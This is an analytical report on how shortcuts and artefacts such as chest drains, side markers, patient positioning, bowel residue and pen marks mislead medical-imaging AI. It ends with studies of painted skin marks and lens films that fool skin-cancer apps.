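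### Why the untreated patient is the one missed

A man might arrive at hospital short of breath and have an X-ray that shows a collapsed lung. It shows no drain, because nobody has diagnosed him yet. A doctor then inserts a drain, and he has three more X-rays over the next few days to check on it. If his lung is still partly collapsed each time, the hospital's archive gains four examples of the disease, three of them with a drain. An AI system could have made the diagnosis only from the first X-ray, because his doctors already knew about the collapsed lung when he had the others.

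The Munich images show how strongly a drain might influence a model trained on similar images. A drain appeared in 73.3% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung and 13.1% of those without, so the presence of a drain would multiply the odds of a collapsed lung by 5.6, and its absence would divide them by 3.3. If two patients had identical lungs that would otherwise score 0.50, the one with a drain would score 0.85 and the one without would score 0.24. At a threshold of 0.50, the model would miss the patient who still needed treatment and flag only the one already receiving it.

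A model's overall sensitivity can hide poor performance on untreated patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test contains 100 collapsed lungs, 80 already treated with a drain and 20 untreated. The model finds 76 of the 80 but only 10 of the 20, so its overall sensitivity is 86% even though it misses half of the untreated cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a regulator could approve a model based on such an overall figure. They also stress that an untreated collapsed lung can be life-threatening, while a treated one usually isn't.

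If a hospital used the model to decide which X-rays a radiologist should read first, the model could delay diagnoses as well as miss them. In the Munich hospital, X-rays with a collapsed lung waited an average of an hour and a half for a report, although reading one takes only a minute or two. Rueckel and colleagues suggest that AI could shorten the wait by moving urgent cases forward. But a model that relied on drains would tend to put treated patients ahead of untreated ones.

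A model that relies on the drain to detect a collapsed lung would also be of little use for treated patients. Once a drain is in place, the doctor wants to know whether the lung has expanded enough to remove the drain. The drain is visible either way, so the model would tend to keep reporting a collapsed lung.

Rudolph and colleagues also tested CheXNet on 563 emergency X-rays with no visible tubes or other foreign material. Its AUC for detecting a collapsed lung was 0.719, down from the 0.889 its developers had reported. Trainee radiologists achieved 0.964, and trainees in other specialties 0.837. A change of hospital can make any model less accurate, but CheXNet's AUC for detecting fluid around the lung was 0.897 on the same X-rays, slightly better than in the original study. One would expect this difference between diagnoses if the model had relied on drains to find collapsed lungs.

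Training can reduce the effect. For Algorithm 2, people outlined the collapsed area in every positive training image to show the model where the disease was. The gap between patients with and without tubes was 0.061, down from 0.166 for Algorithm 1. The outlines may not explain the whole reduction, because Algorithm 2 was also trained on images from more hospitals, including a small number from the hospital where the researchers tested it.

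MedCLIP showed signs of the same shortcut in 2026, so the problem seems to have persisted since CheXNet. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) tests a way of correcting shortcuts, using drains as the example. In its training data, drains appear in 75% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung and 25% of those without, while the test data are balanced. A model that relies on the drain should therefore do worse on the test data than on the training data.

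### Implants, electrodes and jewellery

Metal plates and screws appear bright white on an X-ray and can cover part of the bone. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a CNN on MURA, a public collection of limb X-rays labeled "normal" or "abnormal". It reached an AUC of 0.98 for X-rays with metal hardware, compared with 0.91 overall. The model may have been right to treat hardware as a sign of abnormality, because the labels did too. But if a patient with an old plate breaks the bone beside it, the model could miss the fracture and still be correct in answering "abnormal". A useful test would compare new fractures near metal with healed bones that contain the same kind of plate, but no published study seems to have done this.

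Heart monitor electrodes and pacemakers could mislead a model in a way more like chest drains. Electrodes often appear on patients who are ill enough to need monitoring, and doctors implant pacemakers in patients already known to have a heart problem. A model might treat either device as evidence of disease and underestimate the risk in patients who have neither. No published test seems to separate the effect of electrodes or pacemakers from that of the patient's illness.

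Researchers could test how electrodes affect an AI model's scores without exposing anyone to extra radiation. They could X-ray a phantom, an artificial chest that hospitals use to check X-ray equipment, with and without electrodes stuck to it, and compare the scores. The same method would work for a necklace or a body piercing, which might hide a small tumour or, if only its edge is visible, look like one.

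## How preparation and handling by staff change the result

A radiographer taking a chest X-ray chooses how to position the patient, which machine to use and where to put the small metal letter that marks the left or right side. A nurse who helps a patient prepare for a colonoscopy affects how much of the bowel wall the camera shows. This work is part of ordinary care, and it can cause errors in two ways.

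Some changes remove information, which usually leads to missed disease. Stool can hide a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall), and a scab can hide a melanoma. Other changes leave the disease visible but add a misleading cue, which can make a model either miss disease or report disease that isn't there. For example, a radiologist uses the metal letter in the corner of an X-ray only to tell left from right, but a model may have learned to associate a certain style of letter with pneumonia because the hospital that uses it has many pneumonia patients. Better technique wouldn't help, because the letter is supposed to be there.

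### A metal letter in the corner

The best-known evidence on X-ray markers comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, but only 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Mount Sinai had sicker patients, and its labels also counted cases in which the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

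A CNN trained to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was lower within each training hospital than on the two combined, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 for the NIH alone. The combined AUC is calculated from pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In nearly three-quarters of these pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so a model can rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

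To test this explanation, the researchers trained the same kind of CNN on five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was 5% in every set, but the rate at each hospital varied from set to set.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
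| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The models trained on unequal rates scored better on images from the hospitals that supplied their training data, but worse on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia. The lowest figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.552 to 0.730, which overlaps with the interval for the balanced set. The improvement at the training hospitals is much more certain, and a developer without images from elsewhere would see only that improvement.

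A separate CNN, trained to identify the hospital, correctly classified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Heat maps highlighted the metal letters, but the letters weren't necessary. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Cropping out the corners would therefore not have hidden an image's source. Because the heat maps came from the hospital model, they show that the letters were available as a cue, but not whether the pneumonia model used them.

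Similar differences can exist inside one hospital. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable X-rays from the wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department. The two places used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. A CNN correctly identified which of the two places each of 6,254 images came from. The researchers noticed the reversal only later, when they looked through the images.

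At a new hospital, the model would tend to raise false alarms if the images looked like Mount Sinai's and to miss pneumonia if they looked like the NIH's.

### COVID-19 models and the position of the shoulders

Early in the pandemic, many developers took X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one source and X-rays of patients without it from another. Any difference between the sources, such as the style of the left/right marker, then matched the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) similarly trained CNNs on two datasets to find out what the networks learned. The first combined 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from scientific publications, with the far larger and older ChestX-ray14. The second took images with and without COVID-19 from the Valencia region of Spain, and the researchers expected it to be less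 prone to this problem.

DeGrave and colleagues report that models reached AUCs above 0.99 on held-back images from the collection used for training. On the other collection, the AUCs fell to between 0.70 and 0.76, so the models lost roughly half of their advantage over chance, and simpler models did no better.

The researchers then digitally swapped the side markers of two X-rays. The score of the image without COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The score of the image with COVID-19 fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, which would not change the answer. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size. Only four raised the first image's score by more than the marker did, and none lowered the second's by more.

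Shoulder position also affected the score. In the COVID-19 images, the shoulders tended to reach the top edge. When the researchers moved the shoulders of a negative image into the top corners, its score rose more than 600-fold, from about 0.001% to 0.8%, but the image would still be classified as negative at any ordinary threshold. All these changes were digital edits to single images, so they show cues the models responded to, but not how often a slumped patient or an unusual marker would change a diagnosis.

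Testing at another hospital doesn't expose every cue of this kind, because staff at different hospitals often have the same habits. In both collections, staff had positioned patients with COVID-19 differently from other patients. A model could use that difference and still do well on outside images, so even an AUC of 0.76 may overstate how well the models detected the disease itself.

Later work suggests that careful collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative X-rays. It found both in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists had assembled, but neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. One of the three was BIMCV, a Spanish project that had also supplied DeGrave's team with positive images. The problems with the Spanish models may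 therefore have come from pairing those images with negatives from an older collection. However, images that match in sharpness and contrast can still differ in their markers or the patients' positions.

It remains hard to tell whether a model is responding to a marker on the image or to the machine that took it. Pedersen and colleagues also tested MedCLIP on X-rays from two makes of scanner at a hospital in Alicante. Each make supplied about half of the training images, but only 29 of the 248 collapsed lungs came from the make whose images carry an "R" in the corner. A model that learned this imbalance would divide the odds of a collapsed lung by about 4.3 whenever it recognised that make, and would tend to miss the disease there. The researchers saw a pattern that could indicate such a shortcut, but they could not tell whether the letter or the scanner's background noise caused it. The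 test images from that make also included only four collapsed lungs.

Text in the image can also mislead breast imaging models. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* mentions preliminary results in which a mammography model relied on the label that names the view.

### Portable X-rays and products in use

For a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands with their chest against the detector, and the beam enters through the back. Staff take a portable X-ray at the bedside when the patient is too ill to go to the X-ray room. The detector usually goes behind the patient's back, and the beam enters from the front, which makes the heart look larger. A patient in bed is also harder to position straight and may not be able to take a full breath. A portable X-ray can therefore lose information, and it can also act as a cue that the patient is probably very ill.

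*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two unnamed commercial products on 1,707 X-rays from a university hospital in Ankara. Each patient also had a CT scan, which shows the chest in slices, within two weeks of the X-ray, or within two days for conditions that change quickly. Radiologists used the scan to confirm each abnormality and then judged whether it was visible on the X-ray. Sensitivity counts only the visible abnormalities. "Airspace disease" in the table combines fluid, infection and collapse within the lung.

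| Measure | Product | Standard X-ray | Portable X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity for airspace disease | A | 94.8% | 82.1% |
| Specificity for airspace disease | B | 94.4% | 86.1% |
| Sensitivity for fluid around the lung | A | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Sensitivity for fluid around the lung | B | 72.3% | 44.7% |

For every 100 cases without airspace disease, product A raised about 5 false alarms on standard X-rays and 18 on portable ones. Product B's rate rose from about 6 to 14. The patients may account for part of the increase, since people who need a portable X-ray are sicker and have more abnormalities that a program could mistake for airspace disease.

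The results for fluid around the lung help separate the two kinds of error. Both products read the same portable X-rays, and A's sensitivity was 38 percentage points higher than B's. So in at least 38% of the visible cases, A found fluid that B missed, and the X-ray must have contained enough information to detect it. A's default threshold may be lower, since A also raised more false alarms for fluid overall, but that would not easily explain why B's sensitivity fell so much on portable X-rays when A's hardly changed. B's training may have included too few portable images, or B may depend on a feature that looks different when the patient is lying down.

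For fluid around the lung, product B was more accurate than product A on standard X-rays (89.6% against 86.8%) but less accurate on portable ones (66.8% against 78.0%). A hospital that bought B because of its results in outpatients could find it less accurate than expected in intensive care. The comparison by type of X-ray was exploratory, only 329 of the images were portable X-rays, and both companies may have updated their software since.

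Lying down also changes where the disease appears. In a standing patient with a collapsed lung, the escaped air rises to the top of the chest, where its edge is fairly easy to see. In a patient lying face up, the air collects at the front and near the base of the lung, where an X-ray taken from the front may not show an edge.

In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) evaluated Fujifilm's CXR-AID at the University of Tokyo Hospital, which has used the program since April 2023. They compared X-rays of patients lying on their backs with CT scans taken within six hours, and assessed each side of the chest separately. The program found 76 of 114 collapsed lungs. After adjustment for patients who appeared more than once, its sensitivity was 61.0% and its specificity was 94.3%. It detected air in the upper chest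 in 69.5% of cases but in the lower chest in only 37.5%.

Doctors found the same X-rays difficult. Without the program's help, three trainees had a sensitivity of 46.8% and three specialists 65.6%, on overlapping selections of the images. Most of the program's misses therefore seem to be due to information lost from the images. The program found 97.4% of the largest collapses, those more than 35 mm deep, and 44.9% of the smaller ones. Its sensitivity was about the same with a chest drain as without, unlike that of the research models that relied on drains.

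The program found 7 of 15 collapsed lungs (47%) when the patient was poorly positioned, with the body rotated, and 69 of 99 (70%) when the body was straight. After adjustment for the size of the collapse and other differences, rotation cut the odds of detection by 84%. With so few rotated patients, the true reduction could be from 32% to 96%. Tilting the beam up or down had no clear effect.

Positioning also caused false alarms. The program wrongly reported a collapsed lung in 19 of 340 healthy sides of the chest, and in 10 of those 19 it had marked a fold of skin. When a patient lies on a detector, loose skin can bunch up behind the back and cast a line that looks like the edge of a lung. The line can mislead people too, so human and machine errors overlap. A radiologist may notice that the line continues beyond the ribs, which the edge of a lung cannot do. A radiographer can smooth the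 skin and repeat the X-ray, which exposes the patient to a little more radiation.

### Bowel preparation

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, which are polyps that can become cancer. Detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The patient takes a strong laxative before the procedure, and staff wash away any remaining stool. Doctors commonly grade the bowel's cleanliness on the Boston scale, which gives each of three sections up to three points, for a maximum of nine.

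Residue in the bowel mainly hides information. *Bowel preparation assessment using artificial intelligence*, a review, attributes 35% to 42% of missed adenomas to insufficient preparation. MDedge describes a study led by Liwen Yao in which an AI system graded bowel cleanliness and patients then had a second colonoscopy. The first examination had missed 50.89% of adenomas in patients whose preparation the system judged inadequate and 20.79% in the other patients.

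Smaller differences in bowel cleanliness matter too. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Boston bowel preparation scale score 6 has more missed lesions*, followed 2,352 people who had at least two ordinary colonoscopies within three years. Those whose preparation scored 6 the first time had an average of 1.02 adenomas at the follow-up, against 0.88 for those with scores of 7 to 9. The first examination probably missed some of the additional adenomas.

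Software can't detect adenomas hidden by stool, but it may still help a doctor find others when the bowel is only moderately clean. *Bowel preparation quality and computer-aided detection of adenomas during colonoscopy* (Hassan and Repici, 2025) pooled three randomised trials and found that the software's benefit did not depend on how clean the bowel was. The analysis covered only patients with adequate preparation, so it doesn't show whether the software helps in a dirty bowel.

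A stronger claim comes from a less controlled study. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy May Offset Impact of Suboptimal Bowel Preparation* reports that in 3,163 colonoscopies with AI at one centre, doctors found adenomas in a similar share of patients whatever the preparation. This result calls for caution because the study classed a score of 6 as inadequate, although doctors generally accept it, so some of the "inadequate" bowels were fairly clean. The share of patients with at least one adenoma can also hide missed adenomas, because a doctor who finds one and misses two still counts as successful. In the study by Kim and colleagues, that share did not differ significantly between the groups even though the number of adenomas did.

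Residue can also trigger false alerts, though reports differ widely on how many.

| Study | False alerts per colonoscopy | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Hassan and colleagues | 27.3 | Bowel wall |
| *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Detection of Colon Polyps* | 0.35 | Stool |

In *Computer-aided detection-assisted colonoscopy*, Hassan, Badalamenti and colleagues counted 2.4 false alerts a minute from the bowel wall and 0.3 from the bowel's contents. At those rates, a perfectly clean bowel would have prevented only about a tenth of the false alerts. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Detection of Colon Polyps*, however, 29 of the 52 false alerts came from stool and 10 from folds in the bowel wall.

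The 78-fold difference in frequency is too large for cleanliness to explain. According to the review *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy*, researchers disagree about how long a box must stay on the screen to count as a false alert, with thresholds from half a second to two seconds. Products and their settings also differ. *A comparative study benchmarking colon polyp with computer‐aided detection (CADe) software* found false alerts in 1.2% of video frames with one system and 5.6% with another.

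Most false alerts do little harm, because the doctor can see at once that the box surrounds a bubble or a fold. In the study by Hassan and colleagues, fewer than two per colonoscopy needed a closer look, and each look took about five seconds. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that, in routine use, doctors in American veterans' hospitals removed harmless tissue about as often with the software as without it. This is an indirect measure of false alerts, since a doctor can dismiss many of them without removing anything.

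Some doctors spray blue dye on the bowel wall to bring out the edges of a flat polyp. The dye gives a person more information, but a program trained mostly on undyed bowels might miss the polyp or react to pooled dye. A doctor could test this by recording the same polyp before and after spraying.

### Retinal photographs

A retinal camera shines light through the pupil and photographs the back of the eye, often to look for damage from diabetes. If the pupil is small, too little light gets in, and part of the picture comes out dark. Staff can widen the pupil by dimming the room and waiting, or by giving eye drops. A dark area hides small bleeds from both doctors and programs, so unless someone rejects the picture, the likely error is a missed disease.

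Eyelashes and dirt are more likely to mislead. A lash in front of the lens can leave a blurred streak or a bright haze near the edge of the picture. Dust on the lens can appear as a pale spot, and a program could mistake this for the fatty deposits that diabetes leaves in the retina, or mistake a dark speck for a tiny bleed. These false alarms could affect every patient until someone cleaned the camera. A mark from dirt stays in the same place from one patient to the next while the blood vessels around it change. A technician can recognise it by comparing pictures of several patients, but a program that judges one picture at a time cannot make that comparison.

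A model could use the effects of pupil-dilating drops as a shortcut for detecting disease. Suppose an eye hospital gives the drops to all its patients, many of whom have advanced disease, while a screening van uses them only when a picture fails. In a training set that combined the two, bright and evenly lit pictures would be associated with disease. The model might then give a false alarm for a healthy person who received drops, and a false all-clear for a patient with early disease and a small pupil.

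The accuracy of models that read retinal photographs varies between sites. Zech and colleagues cite a large study by Ting and colleagues in which models had AUCs from 0.889 to 0.983 at outside hospitals and agreed with human experts on 65.8% to 91.2% of images. Those ranges also reflect differences in patients, cameras and the experts themselves, so they don't measure the effect of preparation alone. Photographing the same eyes before and after drops, and again with a clean and a dusty lens, would measure it directly.

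### Pathology slides

To make a slide, a laboratory technician embeds a piece of tissue in wax, cuts a slice a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, lays it on glass and stains it. A scanner then turns the slide into a very large image. Programs usually divide this image into thousands of small tiles, score each one and combine the scores. The errors in the table are inferred from this process, not taken from measured rates.

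| Change | Effect on the image | Likely error by a program | Effect on a pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue folds over on itself | A dark, blurred band | Missed cancer under the fold, or a false alarm if the band looks like crowded cells | Loses the same detail but recognises the fold |
| Pen mark on the glass | Coloured lines or dots over or beside the tissue | Depends on which slides had marks in training | Ignores it, unless it covers the tissue |
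| Stray tissue from another patient | A fragment of real cells in the wrong place | False alarm if the fragment contains cancer | Often notices that it does not belong |

Pen marks could be an especially strong shortcut, for much the same reason as surgical ink on skin. Pathologists often circle a tumour on the glass to find it again. If a hospital scans its old slides for a training set without wiping them, the ink will appear mostly on slides with cancer. A model could then miss cancer on a new slide that nobody has marked.

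Stray tissue is unusual because the misleading object is real disease. A fragment can float from one patient's sample to another's in the water bath that technicians use to flatten the slices. One that covers three tiles of a 10,000-tile slide makes up 0.03% of the image, but a program that reports cancer whenever any tile has a high score would still flag the whole slide. The program would have correctly detected cancer cells, but they came from another patient. A pathologist can see that the fragment lies apart from the main sample or comes from a different organ, and can ask the laboratory to check.

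Staining also varies between laboratories, and a model may be able to recognise the source hospital from it. The experiment with UNI suggests that a diagnosis need not depend much on this information. In the pneumonia study, however, the hospital accounted for much of the apparent accuracy.

Slides are also easier to test than patients. Ink on the glass comes off with alcohol, so a laboratory could scan a marked slide, wipe it and scan it again. Because the tissue would be the same in both images, any change in the program's answer beyond normal variation between scans would come from the ink.

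## Deliberate alteration: painted dots and camera stickers

Someone trying to mislead a program can choose where to put a mark and look for one that works, so a deliberate alteration might do more damage than an accidental one of the same size, such as a patient left slightly rotated by a radiographer. Two experiments have tested deliberate alterations with real cameras. Kügler and colleagues marked the skin of volunteers, while Junsei Oda and Kazuhiro Takemoto covered the camera lens with a patterned film.

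### Marks on eight volunteers

Kügler and colleagues placed dots and lines near moles on eight people and photographed the skin through a dermoscope. Their dataset contains 51 images of clean skin and 111 of marked skin. They ran all of these through 25 neural networks of five designs and calculated two measures:

- susceptibility = (accuracy on altered images ÷ accuracy on clean images) − 1
- robustness = the share of answers that stay the same after the alteration

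A susceptibility of 0 means that the marks did not change accuracy, and −1 means that the network got every marked image wrong. The table uses invented numbers for a network that assigns one of several diagnoses to each of 100 moles, first clean and then marked.

| Answer on clean skin | Answer on marked skin | Moles |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 |
| Right | Wrong | 35 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 |
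| Wrong | A different wrong diagnosis | 5 |
| Wrong | The same wrong diagnosis | 5 |

The network classifies 80 of the 100 moles correctly when they are clean and 55 when they are marked, so its susceptibility is 0.55 ÷ 0.80 − 1, or about −0.31. It gives the same answer with and without the marks for 50 moles, so its robustness is 50%.

The real results were similar. Accuracy fell by 30.8% on average, and half of the answers changed. The fall is relative to each network's accuracy on clean skin, so it doesn't show how accurate the network was to begin with. A network that drops from 90% to 63% has the same susceptibility as one that drops from 40% to 28%, although the second would be too inaccurate to use even on clean skin.

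The two results also show that some of the changed answers corrected a mistake or replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. Even if every network had been perfect on clean skin, a 30.8% fall in accuracy would account for only about 31 changed answers in every 100. A mark that changes the diagnosis unpredictably is less useful to a cheat than one that produces a chosen diagnosis, because most people with a motive to cheat want a particular answer.

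### How many answers would have changed anyway

The paper does not describe a second photograph of the clean skin. To draw on someone's skin, a researcher has to lift the dermoscope and put it back, which changes the angle, the pressure and perhaps the amount of fluid. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions* found that small differences people hardly notice can change a network's answer. If 20% of the answers would have changed between two clean photographs, the marks would be responsible for roughly 30 of the 50 changes in every 100 answers, and the reported robustness would greatly overstate their effect.

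The fall in accuracy is better evidence. A second clean photograph is no harder to read than the first, so it should leave average accuracy about the same even if some individual answers change. Ordinary variation between photographs is therefore unlikely to explain a loss of nearly a third.

The small sample is a more serious problem. All 25 networks judged the same 162 images of the same eight people, so if two of the volunteers had unusual moles, the results for every network would reflect it. Testing more networks makes the results more precise for these eight people but does very little to show whether they hold for anyone else. There were also about two marked images for every clean one, so a single poor clean photograph could affect several comparisons.

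None of the lesions was suspicious for melanoma, so the experiment could find false alarms, or one harmless condition mistaken for another, but not missed cancers. Other studies don't settle whether someone could hide a melanoma by drawing beside it, because their results conflict. Surgical ink raised the scores of harmless moles in Heidelberg, while the coloured patches that Nauta's team inserted into images made cancers look benign.

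Kügler and colleagues submitted the paper to MIDL, a medical imaging and deep learning conference held in London in July 2019. According to MIDL's *Conference Book* (2019), the organisers accepted 47 of the 117 full papers, and this was not one of them. It is also missing from *Medical Imaging with Deep Learning* (2019), the collection of accepted abstracts. The conference displayed every submission publicly, so even papers it didn't accept could circulate and be cited. It is unclear whether a journal later published this one. None of this makes the measurements wrong, but an experiment on eight people that nobody seems to have repeated can't support a precise estimate.

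### A film over the lens

Oda and Takemoto did test melanomas. For *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable*, they searched two app stores in September 2024 and chose three apps that claimed to use neural networks. DermoApp answers only "melanoma" or "not melanoma". SkiniveMD is for health professionals and covers more than 50 skin conditions, and Blemish Types sorts lesions into seven categories.

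The researchers could not see inside the apps, so they trained their own 11 models on 7,000 public images of skin lesions and used each model to design one pattern. They hoped a pattern that misled one model would also mislead a model they had never seen. This often works, because models trained for the same task on similar images tend to make similar mistakes.

They first added the patterns to image files and tried each one on the other ten models. The best pattern for a given model could produce errors on more than 90% of the images. Random patterns produced errors on 15% to 25%, about the same as with no pattern, so the design of the pattern mattered in image files. The model also mattered, since one of the two vision transformers was wrong on at most 48% of images with any pattern designed on another model.

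The researchers tried to make the answer wrong but did not choose which wrong answer the models would give. In the three models whose errors they examined, most of the wrong answers were "vascular lesion", a growth of blood vessels. Only 43 of the 3,015 test images showed one, so a model that answered "vascular lesion" every time would be wrong on about 98.6% of them. A pattern that makes a model put every image in a rare category therefore gets a very high success rate, but it would be of little use to a dermatologist who needed the answer "malignant" to bill for unnecessary surgery.

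For the physical test, the researchers covered the camera of a mobile device with film and pointed it at pictures of melanomas and nevi. The table gives the results for the pattern that had done best on average in the earlier digital tests. Those tests gave a reason to expect this pattern to work, so its results aren't simply the luckiest of the 11.

| App | Melanomas wrong, no film | Melanomas wrong, with film | Nevi wrong, no film | Nevi wrong, with film |
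|---|---|---|---|---|
| DermoApp | 33 of 100 | 83 of 100 | 4 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| SkiniveMD | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Blemish Types | 3 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Errors on melanomas rose from 33% to 83%, from 60% to 85% and from 15% to 60%. For DermoApp, an error means that the app labelled a melanoma "not melanoma". The other two apps can name several diseases, and the researchers counted any diagnosis other than melanoma as an error. If one of these apps called a melanoma a basal cell carcinoma, it would be wrong, but the user would still have a reason to see a doctor.

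### Subtracting the errors the apps already made

The paper's summary reports success rates of 50% to 80% for melanoma. These rates include every wrong answer the apps gave with the film on the lens, even those they would have given without it. Flinn (2025) repeated the figures for health insurance readers in *Skin Cancer Detection Apps Shown Vulnerable to Camera Sticker Hacks, Study Finds*, but did not say how often the apps were wrong with nothing on the lens.

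SkiniveMD misjudged 60% of the melanomas when the lens was clear. Two of the 11 patterns also had a 60% success rate against it, but this rate counts errors the app would make without an attack, and neither pattern raised the error rate.

The rise over the baseline is the better measure of the harm the film does. For the pattern in the table, the rise was 50 percentage points for DermoApp, 25 for SkiniveMD and 45 for Blemish Types. Cleaning the lens would remove only the errors the film adds. If 100 people with melanoma used DermoApp through the film, cleaning the lens would give about 50 of them the right answer, but the app would still be wrong about another 33.

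The test conditions may partly explain why the error rates were so high without tampering, but other studies have also found high rates. The review *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* cites studies in which phone apps rated nearly 30% of melanomas as low risk. DermoApp's 33% is close to that figure, but SkiniveMD's 60% is about twice as high.

Oda and Takemoto also calculated success rates for only the images that each app had judged correctly without the film. With the same pattern, DermoApp then got 51 of 67 melanomas wrong, SkiniveMD seven of eight and Blemish Types nine of 17. This excludes the errors the apps made without the film, but it introduces a different bias. The answers for these images can only stay right or become wrong, so an app that gives inconsistent answers would get some of them wrong on a second try even with a clean lens. The researchers describe SkiniveMD's answers as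 unstable. Two patterns left its number of correct answers unchanged, but one made two of the eight correct answers wrong and the other made four wrong, and each corrected as many wrong answers as it caused.

Counting changes in both directions avoids both problems. For the pattern in the table, it gives these results:

| App | Melanomas that became wrong | Melanomas that became right |
|---|---|---|
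| DermoApp | 51 | 1 |
| SkiniveMD | 7 | 2 |
| Blemish Types | 9 | 0 |

If the film had no effect, an answer that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction. A split at least as uneven as SkiniveMD's would then happen by chance about 18% of the time, so 20 melanomas were too few to show that this film misled the app. A split like Blemish Types' would happen about once in 256 times, and one like DermoApp's almost never. The evidence is therefore strong for DermoApp, reasonable for Blemish Types and weak for SkiniveMD.

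### Three tries for each picture

The researchers tested each image up to three times. For DermoApp and Blemish Types, they recorded an error if any try gave a wrong answer. For SkiniveMD, they used the most frequent answer.

Counting an error when any of three tries is wrong gives a higher error rate than someone taking one photograph would see. If DermoApp gets a melanoma wrong 12.5% of the time and each try is independent, three tries will include at least one error for 33% of melanomas, the baseline the researchers recorded. The 83% recorded with the film would correspond to an error rate of about 45% on a single try. On these assumptions, the film would raise the single-try error rate by about 32 percentage points, compared with the 50-point rise over three tries.

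The true effect on a single photograph probably lies between those two numbers, because an app that gets a picture wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. If the researchers applied the rule the same way with and without the film, the rule can't have created a rise where there was none, but it may have made the rise look larger.

The rule is also the opposite of how a worried person is likely to act. Someone who photographs a mole three times and gets "melanoma" once has good reason to see a doctor, whatever the other two answers were, but that mole would count as a miss in the experiment.

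### The pattern or the film?

The app results lack an obvious control. Oda and Takemoto tried random patterns only in image files and report no app results for a film with a random pattern or no pattern. Any film can soften an image or shift its colours slightly, and that alone might cause an app to miss more melanomas.

There are some hints of this in the results. If the design was what misled the apps, the patterns that caused the most errors in the digital tests should also have caused the most on the apps. On SkiniveMD they broadly did. But the pattern with the lowest digital error rate, an average of about 44% across the other ten models, produced the highest error rate of all on DermoApp, at 86%. On Blemish Types, the patterns with the highest and lowest digital error rates both produced 60%. The comparison is rough, because the digital figures cover seven skin conditions and the app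 figures only melanomas. Still, all 11 films at least doubled DermoApp's errors on melanomas, as one would expect if the film itself caused some of the errors.

The results for nevi suggest the same thing. In the paper's table, none of the three apps did worse on nevi with the film. The paper describes nevi as more resistant to the attack, but a simpler explanation, at least for DermoApp, is that the film makes the app less likely to answer "melanoma". Its answers for melanomas would then become wrong while its answers for nevi stayed right, even if nevi were not resistant. With the film, DermoApp flagged few lesions of either kind, 17 of the 100 melanomas and three of the 50 nevi.

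A missed melanoma is just as dangerous whatever caused the miss, but the cause matters a lot to the argument between the three views. If only a designed pattern causes misses, the weakness matters mainly when someone attacks. If any cloudy film does, a cheap lens protector or a greasy fingerprint could cause the same misses by accident. Photographing the same melanomas through a clear film, a randomly patterned film and a designed film would settle the question, and someone could do it in a few days with equipment the researchers already had.

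### Pictures on a screen

To avoid involving patients, Oda and Takemoto tested the apps on photographs of a computer monitor showing public images, not on skin. A screen emits light instead of reflecting it and is made up of tiny coloured dots, so these photographs differ from the pictures the apps were built for. Without the film, DermoApp was right about 75.3% of the images, although its developer claims 96.8%, and SkiniveMD was right about 57.5%, compared with a claim of about 90%. Blemish Types did better than claimed, with 85.0% against 70.5%, so the screen can't be the only reason for the differences. The mix of lesions was also different.

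An app that already performs poorly may be easier to mislead, since more of its scores will lie close to the threshold. If so, the experiment overstates the film's effect on a good photograph of real skin. The camera and the picture also stayed still during the experiment. When a person holds a phone over their own shoulder, they move and the lighting changes, which could weaken the film's effect or cause separate errors. The researchers call for tests on real lesions under varied lighting and angles.

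The three apps are also a small part of the market. Dermatology Times reports on a review that found 38 AI apps for detecting skin cancer in 2026. The experiment did not include SkinVision or DERM, so the film might affect those apps less or just as much.

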